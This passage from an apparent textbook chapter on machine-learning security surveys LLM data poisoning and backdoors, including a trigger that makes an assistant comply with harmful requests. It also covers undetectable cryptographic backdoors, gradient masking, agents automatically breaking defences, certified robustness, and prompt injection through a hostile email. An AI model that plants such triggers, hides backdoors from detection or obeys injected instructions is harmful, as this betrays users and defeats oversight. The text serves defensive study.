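Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of this text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times, which gave 72 models.

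Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and considered an increase of 50 enough for noticeably degraded text.

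With 250 documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Training on over 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest models.

Clean text probably fails to dilute the attack because it doesn't contain the trigger. No matter how much clean text the developer adds, gibberish still follows the trigger in every document that contains it. The rare word in SpamBayes was a milder case, since nine legitimate emails counted against the attack. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example.

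These results are consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, which permits an overall error of almost zero when β is 0.00016%. The poisoned models wrote normally unless the input contained the trigger, which ordinary text almost never includes.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

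These results do not show that 250 documents could seriously compromise any language model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones, such as taking harmful actions in a specific situation, may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. An attacker also has to get documents into the dataset, though this may not be the hardest part. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset. This is over a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter models.

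### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

An attacker who trains the model can do more than one who only supplies data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on held-out applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants.

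One version uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which checks signatures but cannot produce them. The company adds a signature checker to the model, and the checker treats one part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as it did before.

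If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, it cannot feasibly find one on which the original and altered models disagree. If only one 256-bit string were a valid signature for a given application, a random guess would have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of matching it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method works if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Even with the model's full code, the bank could not find an application on which the two models disagree, but it might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it.

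The other version hides the backdoor from a tester who has the parameters, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It works for certain simple networks, including one that computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

Normally the trainer picks the vectors gᵢ at random and then trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and then picks each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, which reverses the decision.

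Someone who knows k can check this easily. The vectors look random to everyone else, and detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A similar construction for another simple neural network relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

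Neither version has every property an attacker would want. With signatures, seeing some doctored applications does not help anyone else produce new ones, but with the cosine network, anyone who has an original input and its doctored version can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on any input. The cosine network also keeps its random vectors fixed during training, whereas training usually adjusts every layer of a modern network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern could survive such training. They have shown that undetectable backdoors are possible under these assumptions, but not that anyone can plant one in a current language model without leaving traces in its parameters.

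Poisoned data may be a weaker tool for this purpose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Any training procedure that can plant such a rule is also a way to learn it from examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

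Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and it was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. When the secret rule was a complicated calculation on all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. In that case, the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

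This is encouraging for defenders who already have labelled triggers, but finding those is usually the hard part. Kaneko tried Piccolo, a method that searches a model for likely triggers. It provided good enough examples when up to eight particular strings had to appear together, although more examples were often needed, and it mostly failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the parameters or the random numbers, as the loan company does, or who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

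### When the test data is polluted too

So far the test set has been clean. Kearns and Li also measure error on genuine examples rather than on examples from the corrupted source. But developers often collect data from one source and split it at random into training and test sets, so an attacker who corrupts the source corrupts both.

Suppose a malware author gets every file of one family listed as "clean" in the database where the vendor gets its labels. The family makes up 200 of the 1,000 malicious files in the test. A filter trained on correct labels catches 95% of these 200 files, the same rate as for other malware. A filter trained on the corrupted labels lets all 200 through but classifies every other file the same way.

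| Filter | Score with correct test labels | Score with polluted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Trained on polluted labels | 96.7% | 98.7% |

The vendor would choose the wrong filter based on the polluted test, because the test marks the poisoned filter right for passing the 200 files and the good filter wrong for blocking 190 of them.

Each wrong test label changes the number of correct answers by at most one, so if 2% of the test labels are wrong, the score is off by at most two percentage points. That error can still mislead a vendor comparing filters whose scores differ by less than two points. The attacker may not need access to the vendor's systems, because researchers and companies often take malware labels from antivirus products. A file that fools those products can end up with the wrong label in both the training and test sets.

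A random split may put some of the attacker's backdoor examples in the test set. A picture of a stop sign with the attacker's sticker would then have the label "speed limit", and the test would count that answer as correct. The score would not reveal the backdoor, but someone who looked at the pictures might spot it.

The vendor can check for polluted labels by taking a random sample of files and establishing independently what they do, for instance by running them on an isolated computer. If 2% of labels are wrong, a sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one. This doesn't work for very rare poison. If 0.00016% of documents were poisoned, someone who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1.6% chance of finding one. (Answers from a public benchmark can also leak into training data, which inflates scores without anyone corrupting a label.)

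### Provenance, filtering and robust training

Records of where data came from (its provenance) help if an attacker has to impersonate a trusted supplier or alter files after collection. A hash of each file would reveal later changes, but not the dictionary emails, which really did come from strangers, or a web page that was already malicious when the developer first copied it. Souly and colleagues add that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate. Provenance is probably more useful for the test set, which is small enough for a developer to collect and label separately.

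A customer who hires a company to train a model could ask for a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can succeed by tampering with those alone. The customer could supply the numbers, but she would also have to specify the training procedure, and many customers hire a company because they don't know how to do that.

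Filters work best on poisoned data that looks unusual or does obvious damage. Documents full of random tokens should be fairly easy to remove, but fluent German would be harder to distinguish from ordinary text. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model a chosen response that never appears in the training data, so a filter that searches for that response would find nothing.

Another approach is to limit the effect of poisoned examples that do get into the training data. Nelson and colleagues tried recalculating the score thresholds at which SpamBayes labels an email "spam" or "legitimate". Under the dictionary attack, the filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure". For some training methods, researchers can prove that poisoned examples could not have changed a given prediction, provided there are no more than a certain number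 of them.

Developers can also continue training on clean data, as Souly and colleagues did with the German backdoor. This may not work against an attacker who built the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

One suggested defence doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. The defender runs the model on several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the change has little effect. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

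## How can resistance to attack be measured?

After filtering training data, adding noise or training on adversarial examples, an engineer could attack the model and count its mistakes to see how much this helped. However, a stronger attack might find more mistakes, as is also true of the 17.9% error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

Testing gives a lower bound on how often a model fails under attack, but someone who relies on the model for security needs an upper bound. An upper bound requires a proof that no allowed change to a given input can make the model wrong.

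### A bracket on robust accuracy

For a given test set and threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which the model labels every version in B(x) correctly, where B(x) is again the set of versions of x that the attacker can produce. Checking every version is infeasible even for tiny images. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and if the attacker can move each up or down by as many as 8 of its 256 levels, there are up to 17^3,072 versions, or about 10^3,780.

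Robust accuracy does lie between two numbers that an engineer can calculate:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which a certificate has been found, meaning a proof that no version of the input in B(x) changes the model's answer. Every such input counts towards robust accuracy, so certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is at most the accuracy under any particular attack that stays within B(x), because an input that is safe against everything in B(x) is also safe against that attack.

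Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. Attack A fools it on 200 of the 900, attack B fools it on 250, and both attacks succeed on 120. The model's accuracy is 70% under A and 65% under B. But an attacker can try both, and together they fool the model on 200 + 250 − 120 = 330 inputs, which leaves 570 correct, or 57%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this way of scoring, in which each image counts as broken if the best attack for that image succeeds. It requires a record of which inputs each attack broke, because the two percentages alone only place the combined accuracy between 45% and 65%.

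If the engineer can also prove that 400 of the 570 surviving inputs are safe, robust accuracy is between 40% and 57%. The other 170 inputs are undecided because neither an attack nor a proof has succeeded on them. Better attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proof methods can raise the lower bound.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack, lists a model whose accuracy under the strongest possible attack is known almost exactly. Its designers can prove that it withstands every allowed change on 32.24% of test images, and its accuracy under the attacks actually tried is 32.64%. That leaves only about 40 images in 10,000 on which the attacks failed but no proof exists. However, the model labels only 44.73% of images correctly without an attack. Its designers trained it to be easy to verify, which seems to have made it much less accurate. The leaderboard's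 best models are much more accurate under attack but have no such proofs.

### Defences that hide the gradient

High accuracy under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can appear to work just by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Researchers call this gradient masking. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way will succeed.

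Take the stop-sign classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, where changing each pixel by 0.01 moved the score by 1.0 and flipped the answer. Suppose its owner adds a step that rounds every brightness to the nearest tenth. An infinitesimal change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero, and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image as it was. A tester would report that the attack never works. But if the brightness values are spread evenly, a change of 0.01 pushes about one pixel in ten over a rounding boundary, and the rounded value of each of those 1,000 pixels changes by 0.1. The score then moves by

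1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0,

the same as without the defence.

An attacker can find this attack by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model normally to get its answer, but replaces a step like rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Using the approximation to get the model's answer as well works much worse, or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

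Randomness can also hide the gradient. If a defence crops or shifts each image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one random shift may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over many shifts, because

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is a random transformation and f is the model's output.

Other defences run the image through a long loop that gradually removes suspicious changes. Computing the gradient back through the loop multiplies many slopes together. If each of 100 passes shrinks the gradient by a fifth, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it remains. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they don't have to compute the gradient through it.

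They tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, resistance to an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven of the nine depended on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits set by each defence's designers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Some of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, which these figures leave out. The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%.

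Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an evaluation may be suffering from hidden gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who cannot see the parameters does better than one who can, although the second could simply ignore what he sees.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. It could then replace the image altogether, so it should always succeed.
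- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these is a good reason to distrust a result, but a defence that shows none of them may still be hiding its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic and colleagues focused mainly on defences that inject random noise into the network, and concluded that the list is not enough to determine whether such a defence works.

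### Attacks built for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For example, an attacker who knows that a defence includes a rounding step can replace that step with a smooth approximation. By 2020, adaptive attacks had become the usual way to evaluate a defence, and designers were running them on their own defences.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen recently published defences, even though the designers had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defence.

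One reason for the pattern may be that designers see failed attacks on their defence as good news and have little incentive to look further. Another may be that, as Athalye and colleagues point out, breaking a defence takes one successful method, while defending it means showing that no method can succeed. By 2025, later analysis had overturned more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples. Readers can reasonably treat a new defence's reported accuracy under attack as provisional until someone other than its designers has tried to break it.

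### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard set of attacks at least prevents designers from choosing weak ones. AutoAttack combines four attacks, which *Auto-ART* (2026) lists as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The two APGD attacks follow the gradient in many small steps and adjust the step size automatically, but they use different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. Square alters random square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that help. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed where the gradient is hidden. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely accepted.

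RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives some of its results for CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The last column gives each model's lowest known accuracy under any attack, including adaptive attacks.

| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
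| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Larger network, 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE added to an existing model, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The first and third models differ by about one percentage point in test accuracy and by more than 73 points under attack. Someone choosing between them by test accuracy would pick the one the attacker can fool on every image.

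The 73.71% is the leaderboard's best result for this threat model. *VanillaBench* counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard in July 2026, all published between 2018 and 2024, so newer methods that aren't listed may do better. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the RobustBench record is 42.66%, from a model with a test accuracy of 75.22%. Adversarial training has clearly improved since 2018, but even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies some allowed version of more than a quarter of the test images. The allowed changes are small enough that people would still recognise the objects.

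The lower rows show why AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound. MeanSparse is an extra step that removes small variations in a network's internal signals. Adding it to the record-holding network seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been the top score. An attack that used BPDA to get past the extra step reduced this to 73.10%. Neural ODE fell further below the model it builds on, which has an accuracy of 66.56% under the best known attack. The addition appeared to raise this to 71.28%, but adversarial examples made for the original model reduced the new model's accuracy to 64.20%. In both cases, the apparent gain came from making AutoAttack less effective.

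*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that designers don't just tailor their defences to AutoAttack. The organisers also flag results where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. The leaderboard's entry rules discourage defences that merely make particular attacks fail, except in models whose robustness can be proved.

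Adversarial training has withstood attacks better than most defences. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the 2018 method, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that only to about 44%. This is some evidence, but not proof, that the true figure is not much lower.

### Can language models automate the attacks?

If adaptive attacks require an expert to study each defence, most defences will never be tested this way. A language model that can read code and run experiments might do the work with less expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack them. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered by no more than a fixed amount. It succeeds if the model's accuracy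 on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two individual agents performed almost equally well against the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as the other. Results on the course exercises would therefore have been a poor guide to how well either agent could attack published code.

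An earlier version of the same paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the best on real defences, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with a many-step attack. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. Some defences also hid their gradients, and when the gradient existed but pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agents never found the right fix. Giving them the paper that described the defence did not help.

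These results partly contradict Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They meant that no fixed procedure would work on every defence, whereas these agents write new code for each one. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably break more defences. Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the earlier version, so designers have little excuse for not trying them on their own defences.

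An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than a success, since the agent may simply have been unable to run the defence. The highest possible score may also be below 100%, because some defences may withstand every known attack. For example, the 2018 adversarially trained model in the RobustBench table still classifies 44.04% of images correctly under the best known attack. That is just above half of its original accuracy (43.57%), so no known attack has broken it by the standard of halving its accuracy.

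### Proofs by cases and by bounds

Proving that an input is safe means covering every version in B(x). Many networks are built from units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear, and finding the worst input in B(x) is easy. An exact verifier has to rule out a wrong answer for every combination of on and off units. With 1,000 units that could go either way, there are 2^1,000 combinations, or about 10^301, so the verifier needs ways to rule out most of them without checking each one.

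Bound propagation avoids the cases by working out how large and how small each unit's output could be. Consider a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, which the attacker may change by up to 0.1. It calculates

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), score = 0.3 − a − b,

and its answer is right if the score is above zero. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is correct but useless, since it leaves open that the answer is wrong.

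However, a and b cannot both be 0.2, because b is zero if x₁ is larger and a is zero if x₂ is larger. Splitting the problem into these two cases gives a score of at least 0.1 in each, which proves that the input is safe. In this method, called branch and bound, a verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeats.

Better bounds can avoid the split. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.2, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 0.2)/2, the straight line that joins its endpoints. So

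a + b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 0.2)/2 = 0.2,

because the inputs cancel. The score is again at least 0.1. Keeping track of how each bound depends on the inputs preserves the information that a and b cannot be large together.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools that competed on 25 sets of problems. NeuralSAT, which came second, treats verification partly as a logic puzzle. When a combination of units leads to a contradiction, the tool records the reason and skips every other combination that would fail for the same reason. PyRAT, which came third, also allows for a computer's rounding errors, which a proof about exact numbers would ignore.

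Verification tools got 10 points for each property they correctly proved or refuted, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing if they ran out of time. The organisers usually did not know the right answers. If two tools disagreed, the one that claimed to have refuted the property had to supply an input that violated it, and the organisers ran the network on that input to settle the disagreement. A false proof could still go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers partly addressed this with a set of problems meant to test the tools themselves.

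The networks show how far these methods reach.

| Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. Some of the problems for the 138-million-parameter network let the attacker change only one pixel, which is much easier to analyse than a change to all of them. The two vision transformers are much smaller, but their designers still had to make them shallow and narrow, and also limited the attacker to a change of 1/255 per colour value, an eighth of what RobustBench allows. The transformers classify only about 60% and 62% of unattacked images correctly. Exact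 proofs look most practical for small networks with few inputs, such as the one for aircraft.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Like the noise defence against backdoors, it runs an ordinary classifier f on many noisy copies of an input x. The noise added to each number in x has standard deviation σ. The new classifier, g, returns the class that f predicts most often.

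Suppose f gives the top class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and distance means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

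To see where the formula comes from, imagine the cloud of noisy copies around x. A share p of the cloud falls in the region where f gives the top class. When the attacker moves x, the whole cloud moves with it, and he wants as much of it as possible to leave that region. The worst region for the defender is one with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, since a share p of the cloud lies on the near side. After the attacker moves x by a distance r towards it, the share that remains is

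Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). Any other region with the same p loses less of the cloud, so the guarantee holds whatever f is.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from samples. If f gives the same class for all of 1,000 noisy copies, she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be 1.91. Unlike an exact proof, the certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and larger radii require many more runs of the network. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p and the accuracy of g.

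The certificate and RobustBench's main threat model use different measures of distance, so the certificate is easy to overrate. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16. If every number changes by the same amount, the radius covers changes only up to about 5/255. For an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 numbers, the same radius covers changes of less than 1/255.

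### A certificate against poisoning

Certificates can also cover changes to the training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training examples into many separate groups, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each example's group depends only on its own content, so adding one example cannot move any of the others.

Suppose the vendor of the malware filter trains 1,000 models this way, and 620 of them vote "malicious" on a certain file while 380 vote "clean". Each example an attacker adds to the training data affects one group and can change at most one vote. Adding 119 examples could at worst make the vote 501 to 499, and the filter would still block the file. The vendor therefore has a proof that no 119 added examples could have changed this verdict, whatever they contained. Adding 120 could force a tie. Altering an existing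 example can change two votes, because it may remove the example from one group and add it to another.

This also limits backdoors, because poisoned examples can plant a trigger only in the models that train on them, and the other models may outvote them. But a file with the trigger added is a new input, so the vendor has to count the votes on it before claiming a certificate for it.

However, each model learns from very little data. With 100,000 training files, each of the 1,000 models would see about 100. To withstand the 250 documents that were enough to poison Souly and colleagues' language models, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes. This would require at least 501 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text, which is hardly practical for a system whose quality depends on a huge amount of training text.

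### What certificates do not cover

Each of these proofs covers a specified set of changes. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot, or a slight rotation, which may change most pixels by more than the limit. The natural changes to malware are adding or rearranging code, which a limit on how much each number may change does not describe well.

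A certified defence proves that a model gives the same answer for all images near a given one, but not that the answer is correct. Attackers can exploit this. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which changes an image by more than the certified limit, but in ways people hardly notice. The attack searches for an altered image where the model gives that image and all those near it the same wrong label. The defence then issues a valid certificate for the wrong label.

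In a test, the engineer can count only correct answers as certified because she knows the right labels, which she doesn't have when the model is in use. If the certificate for a file covers the attacker's limit, she knows that he gained nothing by changing the file, because the model would have given the same answer to the original. Whether that answer is right depends on the model's accuracy on unaltered files, which she estimates from ordinary test accuracy, with all its assumptions.

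The certified share is an estimate from a sample. If an engineer certifies 4,000 of 10,000 test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points for the share in the population the inputs came from. This again assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. A share measured on malware from 2014 may be badly wrong for malware from 2018, even though every certificate for the 2014 files is still valid.

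An attacker can also choose which input to start from. Suppose 99% of the malicious files in the test set have certificates against every edit he can make. He needs only one file from the other 1%, and if his programs resemble those in the test set, he can expect to find one after trying about a hundred. If he has a copy of the model, he can run the verifier and skip the files it certifies.

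## What is an integrity failure in a system that writes text or takes actions?

Robust accuracy measures how often a classifier still gives the one correct label under attack. If an office manager asks a language-model assistant to summarise her unread emails, thousands of summaries would be acceptable, and comparing the output with a stored answer would mark nearly all of them wrong. A summary with no errors can also fail, for instance by leaving out the one email she needed to see.

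### Facts, instructions and policies

An evaluator could judge an output by whether it is factually correct, does what the user asked, or complies with the developer's policy. An output often meets one of these standards but fails another.

| What the assistant does | Factually correct | Follows the user's instruction | Follows the developer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a story about flying elephants for a user who wants one | No | Yes | Yes |
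| Gives a user accurate instructions for making a weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves an overdue invoice out of a summary because an email told it to | Yes | No | No |

Factual correctness is the standard that depends least on what anyone wants, but it is not always necessary or sufficient for an acceptable output. In an example from Villa and colleagues, a user asks about her next meeting and is told that it is the one after her current meeting, which is correct but useless. The user's instruction is a better standard for that case and for the story, but under that standard, refusing to help with a weapon would be a failure. The developer's policy allows the refusal, but it also gives the developer what Villa and colleagues call a unique authority over what counts as true and ethical, at least without regulation.

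Knowing who the attacker is makes it easier to choose a standard for judging the system's behavior. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which someone else makes the system depart from the user's intent. It seems reasonable to judge jailbreaks by the developer's policy, and prompt injections by the user's instruction within the limits of that policy.

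In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation in a generative system much as they do for a classifier. Their examples include false summaries, hidden sources, and links to fake login pages. An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. An attacker may also hijack an agent so that it performs the attacker's task instead of the user's or alongside it.

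### A security game

In the 2026 formalism of Villa and colleagues, the condition φ applies to the user's prompt, the context (everything else the model receives, such as emails and the developer's instructions) and the result, all taken together. Their security game goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects data and trains a model. The attacker can tamper with the data if the threat model allows it.
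2. The attacker studies the model's parameters or sends it queries, again only if the threat model allows it.
3. He chooses a prompt and, if allowed, the context.
4. The model produces a result, and the attacker wins if φ(prompt, context, result) is false.

The game excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The attacker's score is

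advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p),

where p is the probability of an acceptable result with no attacker. If an assistant fails 5% of the time on its own and 30% of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 25 percentage points. A system is secure to within ε if no attacker with feasible computing power can get an advantage above ε. The same game covers confidentiality and availability, because φ can also require that the result reveal nothing private and that the system keep working for legitimate users.

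Nobody can run this game to test a general assistant because φ cannot be implemented, as Villa and colleagues state. No program can decide whether an arbitrary answer is correct, useful and harmless. A practical benchmark therefore needs tasks narrow enough for a program to check the outcome.

### Instructions and data in one channel

When the office manager asks for her summary, the application joins the developer's instructions, her request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Markers can show where an email begins, and training can teach the model to give emails less authority. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but nothing in the computation prevents it from doing so. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model processes as data.

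Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent defense because, according to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

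Suppose one of the emails comes from an attacker posing as a supplier, and contains a line addressed to the assistant. What the attack breaches depends on what that line makes the assistant do:

- If the assistant reports the attacker's bank account as the supplier's, the manager may pay the wrong person. This breaches integrity.
- If it forwards a contract from her inbox to the attacker, this breaches confidentiality. It also breaches integrity, because she asked for a summary and not for any forwarding.
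- If it works through a very long task before answering, or stops using its search tool, this breaches availability.

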